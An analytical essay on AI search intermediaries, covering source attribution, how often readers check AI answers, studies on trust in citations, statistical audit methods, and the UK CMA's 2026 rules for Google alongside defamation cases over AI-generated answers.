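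Authors can lose credit as well as money. Ozturkcan describes a student who looks up a health condition and reads an AI answer that names no doctor or medical association. Copyright law might permit the whole answer, but the student will credit the platform with the knowledge and has no way to judge who stands behind the claims. Ozturkcan calls this an *epistemic injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers.

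Payment alone would not repair the loss described in this argument, but the argument applies less widely than it may seem. Ozturkcan's definition of zero-click AI covers only answers without prominently visible sources, so it excludes an AI Overview with clear links, even if nobody clicks them. The comparison with Fricker's work is also loose. In her best-known cases, people disbelieve a speaker out of prejudice. The student believes what the doctors wrote but doesn't know that they wrote it, which is more like plagiarism.

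### Effects across many answers

Some harms are visible only across many answers. Suppose 100 newspapers each report the drug trial in one sentence, and 60 mention the strokes while 40 mention the bleeding. Any one reader may learn only one of these facts, but both circulate, and people who compare reports will notice the difference. Now suppose everyone gets the news from one AI system. Its model scores the sentence about strokes slightly higher, so the system outputs that sentence every time. Each answer is as accurate as the newspaper reports were, but the public no longer learns about the bleeding.

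Lazar argues that an intermediary can have great power over a society even if its effect on each person is trivial. A rule about individual deliveries doesn't account for this kind of power, since every author and reader could be satisfied with their own exchange.

It is unclear whether AI search has reduced variety in practice. Interface reports an experiment with four AI tools and 100 British news queries, in which one outlet supplied 34% of the journalistic sources. It also cites research in which ten outlets received 80% of the mentions of news organisations in AI Overviews. But ordinary search results are concentrated too, and the studies that compare the two disagree about which is more concentrated.

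Networks also have problems that no single delivery reveals, and engineers kept the end-to-end argument despite them. Saltzer and colleagues note that the ARPANET's delivery acknowledgements helped the network control congestion. Clark and Blumenthal add that only measures inside the network can stop attacks that flood it with traffic. A defender of the delivery rule can likewise leave variety to separate, system-wide measures. Ozturkcan, for example, proposes regular public audits of the languages, regions and sizes of the outlets that AI answers draw on.

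The comparison with congestion is limited because a network can slow everyone's traffic without changing what anybody says, while an operator that wants more variety may have to change the answers. It could lead with the bleeding 40% of the time, as the newspapers did, but then a random draw would mean that some people with a history of ulcers were told only about the strokes. For the drug trial, the operator can avoid this by giving both results in every answer. But a contested political question may have twenty serious positions, too many for a short answer, and choosing the ones that best suit each person asking may not keep all twenty in circulation.

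## Can anyone check what an AI intermediary delivers?

In careful file transfer, a program makes the final check automatically and with almost no effort. To check an AI answer, a reader must open the cited pages and compare them with the text. This takes minutes at best, and the EBU's journalists found it could take hours. A reader who did it every time would lose the time the AI had saved. The end-to-end argument therefore helps with AI search only if readers check anyway, or if better design can make checking much easier.

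### How often people open the sources

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

These figures do not prove that summaries put people off clicking, because the pages with and without summaries answered different kinds of searches. Google showed a summary for 8% of searches of one or two words, but for 53% of those with ten words or more. Someone who asks when the clocks go back might not have clicked on anything even without a summary, whereas someone who types "facebook" wants a link. Chapekis and colleagues later used the same data to compare searches of similar length and form, and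 allowed for each person's habits. They found that the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when a summary was present, but they could not control for what each person wanted.

The researchers also did not see the pages that people saw. They reran the March searches in April, so they may have recorded some people as seeing a summary that Google had not shown them. Random errors of this kind would usually make the difference look smaller than it was.

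The browser-extension study that found a drop of about 40% in clicks was an experiment, and it shows that AI Overviews caused the drop. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) is an early account of the study. For two weeks, the extension hid AI Overviews from 374 people and left them in place for 396 others. On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 outside links per search, compared with 0.61 for people who could not. The share of these searches with no outside click was 72% with the AI Overview and 54% without it. On searches that triggered no AI Overview, the two groups behaved alike.

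Agarwal and Sen report in a later article that links inside AI Overviews attracted about 8% of all clicks. Pew's figures imply a similar share, about 11%.

People may click a link to read further or to buy something rather than to check the summary. But even if every click in Pew's data had been a check, people would have moved on from about nine in ten summaries without checking them.

### What readers gain and what they miss

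One benefit of AI search is speed. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The AI group took 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for the search engine group, and rated the experience 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1. On the four routine choices, the groups were about equally accurate.

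The researchers had picked the fifth choice because the tool tended to get it wrong. For one car, it often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. With ordinary search, 93% of people chose the right car, compared with 47% with the AI tool. People could easily have checked by asking the tool again about that one car, but nobody who had received a wrong figure did. Afterwards, the AI group rated its results as reliable as the ordinary search group rated theirs.

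GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. But as errors become rarer, checking becomes less worthwhile. Suppose a check takes two minutes. A reader who checks everything spends 100 minutes for each error found if one answer in 50 is wrong, and almost 17 hours if one in 500 is. Readers who stop checking at that point are sensible, except when a mistake would have serious consequences.

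In a much larger experiment, AI answers led people to read slightly more. The Washington Post tested the answers in its own archive in October and November 2024, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*. Of 37,561 readers, 10,922 saw an AI answer above the usual results, with links to up to five articles. These readers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened about 6% more articles overall (0.82 × 1.29 ≈ 1.06). The share of searches that led to a click on an ordinary result fell by 21 percentage points, while clicks on the cited articles rose by 14 points.

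Lee and colleagues also found that AI answers exposed people to a wider range of topics and gave them more information in common. This is good evidence against the fear that AI search must narrow what people read. However, they counted an answer as consumed once it appeared on the screen and inferred its topics from the articles it cited, so an answer that nobody read, or that misreported every article, would have counted just the same. When they counted only the articles people opened, they found no significant difference in how widely individuals read.

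Readers followed the Post's citations far more often than Google's, perhaps because people who search a newspaper's archive want to read its articles. All the Post's links led to the Post, while extra searches on Google could keep people there without sending any publisher more readers.

AI search may also affect the questions people ask. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 people research a disputed subject, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. Some used ordinary search and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4, with both systems drawing on the same balanced set of documents. The researchers classified each query by whether it favoured the person's existing view. The share of queries favouring that view exceeded the share opposing it by 1.5 percentage points with ordinary search and by 15 to 16 points with the chatbot, whether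 or not the chatbot gave references.

The chatbot users' essays were no more one-sided and their stated opinions shifted no further, but afterwards the users favoured an article on their own side more strongly. Each session had only three or four queries. Still, the result points to an error that checking citations cannot catch. Someone who asks only about the benefits of universal health care could verify every link in the answer and never read about the costs.

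### Trust in citations

Being able to check an answer can reassure people even if they never do. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot anything they liked and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with random ones from other people's questions. Citations increased trust, but five increased it no more than one. Random citations also increased trust, though less than relevant ones.

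People only had to rest the mouse on a citation's number to see where it led, but they did this for just under 10% of the answers with citations (193 of 1,976). When the citations were random and people had looked at them, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. This suggests that looking removed the unearned trust, but people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look.

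Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed text from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 Americans. References increased trust on average, and broken or invented ones increased it as much as valid ones. The effect was clear for questions about inflation and about AI replacing jobs, but not for those about vaccines or immigration. An invented reference can look relevant, while a web address from someone else's question can look out of place, which is probably why Ding and colleagues found that people trusted random links less than relevant ones.

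An operator can therefore gain trust by adding citations without making sure they are right, since few readers will find out. With a newspaper article, a few careful readers can protect the rest. If 300 people read it and each has a 1% chance of checking a given claim, the chance that at least one checks it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A correction then helps everyone. But an AI system may write a different answer for each person, so a reader who finds an error may be the only one who saw it.

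### Designs that make checking cheaper

Operators could have an ordinary program insert quotations. The model would specify a page and where the quotation starts and ends, and the program would copy that passage from a stored version of the page. Because the model wouldn't write the quoted words, it couldn't alter them, as happened in Perplexity's version of the "savage pay cuts" quotation. The operator would have to keep a copy of the page, and the model could no longer trim a quotation to fit its sentence. The model could still attribute the quotation to the wrong speaker or end it just before an important footnote.

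*Claim-level citations* link each statement to the passage that supports it. A reader can then compare two sentences instead of searching a whole page, and software such as SourceCheckup has less text to examine. There is little evidence that readers would use them. Ding and colleagues found that people shown five citations were more likely to look at one than people shown a single citation, but those citations applied to the whole answer. The links would clutter the page, and wrong ones might make an answer look even better researched. Claim-level citations also cannot reveal omissions. If a summary doesn't mention that a drug causes serious bleeding, it has no statement about bleeding to link to a source.

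Labelling rewritten text would let readers know that the words are not the publisher's, which would partly meet the W3C architecture group's call for honesty. Li and Aral found that participants trusted the same text less when they believed AI had produced it. But a general label lowers trust in accurate and inaccurate passages alike, and doesn't show readers what to check.

Highlighting doubtful passages is more useful. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues marked a figure in red if the model gave it a probability of 50% or less. On the choice where the tool tended to be wrong, 26% of people picked the right car without highlighting. The share rose to 53% with red highlighting, and to 58% when the more certain figures were also marked in green. Many people noticed the red and asked again.

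More than four in ten still chose wrongly, and the researchers had made sure that the wrong figures were ones the model was unsure of. A mistake the model was confident about would have appeared in green. Operators may also hesitate to adopt the design, because Li and Aral found that highlighting made people trust AI answers less, even when it marked the confident parts too.

A plain source view would show links without any AI text. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the closest evidence on such a view, people were about as satisfied with AI Overviews hidden as with them shown. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change to their search pages or were unsure. Google already offers a plain source view to anyone who adds "udm=14" to the address of a search. Some participants sent to AI Mode in the experiment installed other extensions that added it automatically.

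People who use a plain view lose the time that a good summary would save them. The experiment also doesn't show that many people would switch to a plain view, because the researchers chose which view participants saw. A plain view still uses Google's ranking, and it may not help people check a summary, since Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results.

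Readers could also have a setting that overrides the ranking. For example, someone could tell a search tool to put Housefresh first whenever it has reviewed the product, much as Doctorow wants email users to be able to permanently overrule the spam filter. Readers could easily check whether the tool complied, because they would know what they had chosen. The evidence for this setting is weak, and some of it is discouraging. When Sharma and colleagues gave a chatbot the same opinion as its user, the user's queries became more one-sided. Some people would probably choose only sources they agreed with, though the delivery rule gives them the right to do so. The setting also wouldn't stop the model from misreporting the page that the reader had put first.

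### Auditing the exact-match rule

Readers need not do all the checking themselves. A regulator or researcher can test an intermediary on everyone's behalf, and the easiest promise to test is that it returns a named source when someone asks for it. An audit could work as follows:

1. List many thousands of articles, papers and reports whose publishers allow the system to use them. Remove any title that could refer to something else, then draw 300 at random.
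2. Define a pass in advance. For example, the first link must lead to the item on its publisher's own site, so a copy elsewhere fails.
3. Ask for each item once, by title and publisher, in a new session with no history. Spread the requests over several days.
4. Have a program compare the addresses and count the failures.

Suppose the system fails on a proportion *p* of such requests, and each result is independent. The chance of seeing no failures in 300 tests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. If *p* is 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so a system with that failure rate would pass all 300 tests less than one time in 20. An auditor who finds no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same limit. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000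 tests without a failure.

A regulator should hesitate to require a perfect score. With 300 tests, it would have a 26% chance of rejecting a good system that fails only once in 1,000 requests. A longer test that allows a few failures would be fairer.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the auditor requests each of 30 articles ten times, and the system either always finds a given article or never does. There are then only 30 independent tests, and a clean result puts the failure rate below about 9.5%, not 1%. The result also applies only to the kinds of items on the list, so a system that finds every newspaper article could still miss most small blogs.

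### An audit of services that resell AI models

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to another kind of intermediary. It tested 20 services that resell access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A reseller passes the customer's request to a model and returns the answer, and it can change either. The researchers looked for harmful additions, such as a hidden command, in 3,332 answers to requests about programming and setting up software. They confirmed none, which gives an upper limit of 0.09% on the rate of such additions. They warn that the answers were not fully independent, that their screening may have missed something, and that a dishonest service could wait for a customer with passwords worth stealing.

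Some of the violations were easy to recognise. Four services returned instructions to run a tool even though the request had forbidden it. Customers are billed by the token, a unit of text, and five services reported thousands more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. For one question, the official count was 36, but two resellers reported 4,416. The researchers confirmed that one of the five services had billed for the extra tokens, but they couldn't check the balances at the other four.

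It was much harder to tell whether customers were getting the model they had paid for. The researchers asked each service 25 difficult questions five times and compared its accuracy with the official model's. Nine of the 20 services differed enough to be flagged, but either a cheaper model or altered instructions could have caused the difference. The test could also miss substitution. It flagged only 4% of simulations in which about a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers came from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

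When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of service and model, seven combinations gained or lost a flag. Some of these changes may have been random, but the results of a single audit clearly do not stay reliable for long. This also applies to audits of search tools, because operators can change the tools overnight.

### Why a fair summary has no pass mark

The audit of resellers had the official model's answers for comparison, and the exact-match audit has a correct web address, but a summary has no such reference. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu, 2025) proposes creating one with the author's help. In the proposed system, an AI interviews the author of a research paper and turns the interview into a structured record, which the author can correct before anyone uses it. Reviewers then question an AI that is supposed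 to answer only from this record.

A small trial used five published computer science papers, with experts playing the authors. The system answered 82% of questions accurately when the record contained the answer. When the record lacked the answer, the system made up a plausible one 31% of the time. The researchers generated ten records from the same interview, and a limitation that the author had mentioned appeared in only seven. They recommend linking each item in the record to the author's own statement, which is a form of claim-level citation.

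Ten records are too few to measure this kind of loss precisely. Even if they were independent and made with identical settings, which they weren't, seven out of ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. More records would narrow the range but wouldn't settle whether leaving out the limitation is a failure. Rafi and colleagues call the inconsistency unacceptable, and it is for a reviewer deciding whether to accept a paper, but the omission might be fine for someone who wanted one sentence on what the paper was about.

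The calculation for the exact-match audit requires each test to have a result that doesn't depend on who grades it. Suppose two competent graders read the same 300 summaries, and one calls 15 unfair (a 5% failure rate) while the other calls 60 unfair (20%). Reading 3,000 summaries would make each figure more precise, but the gap could remain because the graders disagree about what fairness requires. If an auditor averaged the two figures, the result would still depend on which graders the auditor had hired.

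A regulator could avoid the disagreement by writing a checklist. For example, a summary of a drug trial might have to state the main benefit and every serious harm listed in the abstract. The checklist could have a pass mark, and it would catch a summary that left out the bleeding. But an operator could still pass by describing the benefit vividly and the harm vaguely at the end. News reports and court judgments would also need different checklists, and writing each one would involve the same arguments about what matters.

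Asking authors to approve summaries would also produce a yes-or-no result, but most web pages have no author available to do this. Authors also have their own interests. A manufacturer might approve a summary that mentioned only the strokes its drug prevented.

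## What do laws and regulators require of AI search?

Britain's rules for AI search mostly don't define what makes a summary fair. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to write rules of conduct for that one company. In June 2026 it imposed two that affect AI answers. The first lets publishers keep their pages out of the answers, and the second governs how Google ranks pages. According to Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, no major regulator had previously forced Google to give publishers a formal say over the use of their work in AI search.

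### The right to keep a page out

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 3 June 2026, protects anyone who puts content on the web, in any country, when Google shows AI output to someone in the UK. It covers both training, which builds the model, and *grounding*, which gives the model pages to use in a particular answer.

| Duty | What Google must do | Deadline |
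|---|---|---|
| Choice | Let publishers withhold content from training and grounding, both in search features such as AI Overviews and in other products such as Gemini | 3 December 2026 |
| Detail | For grounding in search, let publishers withhold one directory of a site or a single page | 3 December 2026 for directories, three months later for pages |
| Transparency | Explain how it uses publishers' content and what the controls cover, and give publishers figures on how people engage with their content in AI search features | 3 December 2026 |
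| Attribution | Take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, give users a clear way to reach it, and explain how it ensures and measures factual accuracy | 3 December 2026 |
| No retaliation | Not penalise publishers who use the controls, for example by ranking them lower in the rest of search | 3 December 2026 |

The ban on retaliation makes it practical for publishers to use the choice. AI Overviews rely on the same crawler as ordinary search, so a newspaper that blocked the crawler would have risked its place in the ordinary results too. Unlike the other duties, the ban also applies to what Google shows people outside the UK. The CMA added it because publishers might fear that Google would lower their rankings in other countries.

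The opt-out has two exceptions. Google doesn't have to remove content that it used to train a model before the publisher opted out. It also may use open-source datasets that happen to contain the publisher's content, though it must not get around an opt-out by acquiring the content elsewhere, for instance by paying another company to crawl the site. Many publishers objected to the exception for datasets, and the CMA replied that anyone can use them.

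### Google's objections

Google opposed several of these duties, and the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) sets out the arguments. Google said that controls for single pages would require it to recrawl pages constantly, at a cost to itself and to publishers, and would give users an inconsistent experience. The CMA had seen no evidence that more crawling would be necessary, and noted that Google already offers controls for single pages for other purposes. Many sites also have only some pages that they could withdraw without serious harm. Google then accepted that such controls were feasible but said they would take nine months to build, and the CMA gave it that long.

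Google and publishers also disagreed about fine-tuning, extra training that adapts a model to a particular job. Google argued that fine-tuning has nothing to do with publishers' lost visits, and that excluding pages from it could make Google's systems worse at judging those pages' relevance. Publishers feared that Google would use fine-tuning to get around the ban on grounding. The CMA sided with the publishers, and Google later told the CMA that the decision probably wouldn't require a new control.

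Google did better on attribution. The CMA first suggested that Google credit every source that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google replied that those sources are hard to identify and that it might have to display dozens of irrelevant ones, and the CMA dropped the phrase. Under the final wording, attribution should be clear and accurate, but Google can take account of "design aesthetics" and the variety of its sources. That leaves a lot of room to argue about whether any particular answer complies.

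The CMA also dropped the idea of asking Google to publish figures on how accurate its AI answers are. It accepted that such answers can't always be right, and that figures from Google alone would disadvantage the company without letting anyone compare it with its rivals. This is a loss for readers, because an explanation of how Google measures accuracy is much less useful than the measurements. The CMA could have asked for the measurements in confidence.

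Some publishers wanted a way to demand corrections when Google misattributed their work. The CMA thought this too onerous, because Google indexes several billion websites and might have to handle complaints from many of them. An unhappy publisher can withdraw the affected page instead. But if an AI Overview credits a publisher with an opinion it never expressed, as Gemini did with SVT, withdrawing the page might not stop the model from repeating the claim.

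Many publishers instead wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. A publisher could then block one and allow the other, and see from its own records which had visited. Google called this an extreme structural remedy. The CMA thought it would work about as well as the controls but cost more, since small costs to each site add up across the web. It also pointed out that separate crawlers would not prove that Google kept the two collections of pages apart internally, so someone would still have to monitor that.

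For now, most of the evidence about compliance will come from Google. The CMA dropped its proposal to begin with an independent audit. Google must instead submit a plan, then report every six months for the first year and annually after that if the CMA is satisfied. The CMA can still demand documents or commission an outside expert if it has doubts.

### What opting out achieves

On the day of the CMA's decision, Google announced a new setting in Search Console, its tool for website owners, and began testing it with some British sites. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, it also reported over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than a billion for AI Mode. By 31 August the setting and a set of performance reports were available worldwide. The reports showed how often a site's pages appeared in AI features but not how often people clicked on them,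 according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026). Google still had to add click data by the December deadline, because the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement*, a summary for publishers, lists clicks and click-through rates among the figures Google must provide.

When a site uses the setting to opt out, Google's AI features stop linking to it as well as using its text, according to the help page *Search generative AI control*. A newspaper therefore can't allow links while refusing summaries. This is awkward for the delivery rule, because if a reader asks AI Mode for an article by its exact title, the opt-out prevents AI Mode from linking to it even though the newspaper is happy to provide it. The reader can still find the article through ordinary search, but that helps less if Google moves more of its users to AI Mode.

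Opting out also doesn't stop Google from answering the question. Google warns publishers that other sites' content will still appear and may resemble theirs. Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives a rough idea of the effect on clicks. For every 1,000 searches that triggered an AI Overview, people clicked on about 380 outside links when they could see it and 610 when they couldn't, a difference of 230. If 8% of the 380 clicks went to links inside the Overview, that would be about 30. If ten newspapers cover the same story and one opts out, Google can still write its Overview from the other nine, so that newspaper loses its share of the 30 clicks and the 230 missing clicks don't return. If all ten opted out and nobody else had the story, Google would have nothing to summarise and the clicks might return.

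The opt-out is therefore most useful to a publisher with material that nobody else has. Housefresh might qualify because it runs its own tests of air purifiers, but it would lose that advantage once another site rewrote its reviews. For publishers of ordinary news, opting out works only if many of them do it together.

Some respondents to the CMA's consultation suggested that publishers may feel unable to opt out because AI Overviews are so prominent. One argued that Google's bargaining power had undermined a European Union copyright directive that gave publishers the right to refuse or to charge. The CMA still expects the opt-out to help publishers negotiate. In *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (January 2026), it said it would wait 12 months to see the effects before deciding whether to act on fair terms for content. After Google announced its new AI search features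 in May, the CMA said it could bring this work forward.

Google may also be able to pay publishers to give up their right to opt out. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google*, reported in July that new deals with Google mean publishers can't opt out of AI indexing. The CMA's rule forbids Google to "seek to prevent" publishers from using the controls, so these terms might be open to challenge. But the CMA hoped the opt-out would lead to roughly this kind of deal, in which a publisher is paid to stay in. It is hard to say how much Google has to pay for such a promise to count as a fair exchange.

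### Ranking without favouritism

The second rule comes from another CMA *Notice under section 19(1)*, dated 17 June 2026, and Google has until 17 December to comply. It applies to unpaid results, including those inside AI Overviews and AI Mode, and to where Google places ordinary results relative to its AI features. Google must use "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". In particular, it must not consider whether a publisher

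- advertises on Google
- has any other commercial arrangement with Google
- has opted out of AI search features or of Google services outside search
- has exercised its legal rights against Google.

Google must also apply the same criteria to its own products as to equivalent products from other companies.

The ban on considering commercial arrangements is stricter than a ban on letting them override relevance. If two reviews of an air purifier are equally relevant, Google may not rank its partner's review first because of the partnership.

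The third item on the list is relevant to the unexplained finding that websites that opted out of Gemini appear less often in AI Overviews than in ordinary search. The first rule's ban on retaliation protects a publisher's position only outside AI features, but the ranking rule also applies inside them. From 17 December it will therefore be unlawful for Google to rank these sites lower in AI Overviews because they refused Gemini. Google may be complying if training has led the model to select other sites more often. The CMA, unlike outside researchers, can demand internal records that would help to establish the cause.

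The word "objective" is much less clear. Some businesses asked the CMA to define it by standards that outsiders could verify. The CMA answers in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) that a plain reading is clear enough, and elsewhere it gives relevance and quality as examples of objective criteria. This raises the old dispute over search neutrality, since nobody has shown how much each kind of relevance should count. The list of forbidden reasons is easier to enforce because it rules out particular causes of a ranking without defining the correct ranking.

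A list of forbidden reasons for ranking sources will miss many model preferences. A retriever that ranks a machine-written copy above the human original, for example, does so whether or not the publisher advertises. One could argue that a preference for fluent prose isn't an objective measure of quality, but the CMA's definition, if it has one, gives little help in deciding.

Google must also give publishers 30 business days' notice of important ranking changes they can respond to, such as a new spam policy, and 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. The CMA's example of the second kind is BERT, a language model that Google adopted in 2019 to interpret searches better. Google had argued that long delays would leave users exposed to spam and malware. The CMA accepted the shorter period for changes publishers can't respond to, and it lets Google withhold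 details that would help people manipulate the results. Content farms may still get six weeks to prepare for a policy that targets them.

The CMA originally wanted Google to investigate whether its own changes were harming British markets. Google objected that this was the regulator's job, and the CMA agreed. Google now has to pass complaints to the CMA if at least 50 publishers send feedback about a change within 30 business days. A complaint doesn't count if it is only about one publisher's position relative to another. Titles owned by the same company count separately, so a newspaper group with 50 local papers could reach the threshold by itself. Britain may have fewer than 50 independent sites that test air purifiers, so those sites might not be able to reach it on their own.

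Google also asked for freedom to experiment. The CMA exempts new features for up to six months from the duty to treat Google's products like everyone else's. It refused to extend this exemption automatically to improvements in existing features, an extension that would have covered much of Google's work on AI Overviews. Google can apply for permission when it needs to test a major improvement.

### The European investigation

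The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode in December 2025. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, the Commission is concerned that Google builds its answers from publishers' content without appropriate compensation, and that publishers can't refuse without losing access to Google Search. Google replied that the investigation risked stifling innovation.

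The setting that Google has since introduced worldwide partly addresses the second concern, but not compensation, which the CMA has postponed. If the Commission eventually required payment, it would have to decide how to divide the money among the sources of a combined answer. Publishers would also have a reason to want their work in AI Overviews even if nobody clicked through to it.

### Who is responsible for a false answer?

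Competition rules govern Google's dealings with publishers. When an AI answer contains a false statement about a person, courts have to decide whether the operator made the statement itself or passed on someone else's.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law whose passage provoked the dispute Reed wrote about, is the main protection for intermediaries in the United States. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". A service is itself a content provider if it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. The law therefore draws almost the same distinction as the one between relaying a text and generating one.

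Courts have applied Section 230 generously to ordinary search. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Colin O'Kroley had searched Google for his own name and found a result in which it appeared right after the words "indecency with a child". Those words belonged to a different case in the same list of court decisions. The result was badly misleading, but a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only reproduced and trimmed other people's text. If an AI system had read the same list and written that O'Kroley was accused of indecency, the defence would be much weaker, because nobody else would have written that sentence.

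Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point in 2023, during Supreme Court oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*. He suggested that AI can produce content that goes beyond picking, choosing or digesting what others have written, and that Section 230 would not protect that content. The Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. An operator could reply that a faithful paraphrase adds nothing to the source. That argument is reasonable for a summary of one article, but it fails when the system adds a false accusation that appears in no source.

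An AI company can win a defamation case without Section 230 immunity. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and its answer falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without relying on Section 230. It ruled on the grounds that the journalist had not believed the claim and had seen a warning that ChatGPT could be wrong, and that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any loss. Google may find it harder to defend a case about AI Overviews on those grounds. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview which stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River said it had lost customers as a result.

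German courts have been more willing to treat automated text as the words of the company whose system produced it. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which Google's autocomplete had suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" after a businessman's name. It held that the suggestions were Google's own content, but that Google was liable only once it knew of the violation. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court went further, treating a false statement by Grok, xAI's chatbot, as the company's own and issuing an interim injunction against xAI. Grok's account on X had said that Campact, a campaigning organisation, received taxpayers' money. Such an injunction only requires the company to stop making the statement, and courts grant it faster and on less evidence than a final judgment.

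That same month, a Frankfurt court dealt with an AI Overview about penis enlargement surgery. An association of doctors argued that the text was wrong and that its members were losing visits because of it. The court found that the text was not false when read as a whole and refused to ban it, but accepted that false information in an AI Overview could be an unlawful abuse of Google's market power. This gives publishers and professionals a possible claim even when an answer doesn't mention them.

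Treating the operator as the speaker fits the view that it should be responsible, as a sender is, for what its model writes. It also gives the operator a reason to quote instead of paraphrasing, at least in the United States, where the operator is more likely to keep its immunity if it quotes exactly. But as O'Kroley's case shows, a system can mislead people using only exact quotations. Operators might also respond by refusing to answer questions about named people, even when a reliable source has the answer.

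### A reader who asks for a source

None of these rules gives readers the right that Doctorow and the EFF want for them. Suppose someone in London types the exact title of a newspaper article into Google, and the article appears fourth, below an AI Overview and two other newspapers' reports. The publisher rule would let the newspaper remove its work from the Overview. The ranking rule would forbid Google from favouring the other newspapers because they advertise. But it wouldn't require Google to put the requested article first if another objective criterion placed it fourth, although an exact title match should normally count in the article's favour. Defamation law would apply only if the Overview made a false claim about someone.

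Readers would also have trouble complaining, because the ranking rule's feedback and appeal procedures are for publishers. The CMA must consider the benefits to consumers before imposing a rule, and it expects both rules to benefit them, but it has not given readers a claim to a particular source. The closest provision is the duty to provide "a clear means to access" content, which applies to sources that Google has already chosen to use in an AI answer. It helps a reader follow a citation, but not obtain an article that Google left out.

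Britain has done more to help users leave Google. On the same day as the ranking rule, the CMA required Google to let people transfer their search data to other companies. It has also proposed a rule on users' choice of search service. On 26 October it published the responses to its consultation, *Google's general search services* (2026). These measures resemble the EFF's right of exit. They could help a reader who has noticed that Google isn't delivering what they ask for, but someone who reads an AI Overview and never learns that the article exists has no reason to switch.
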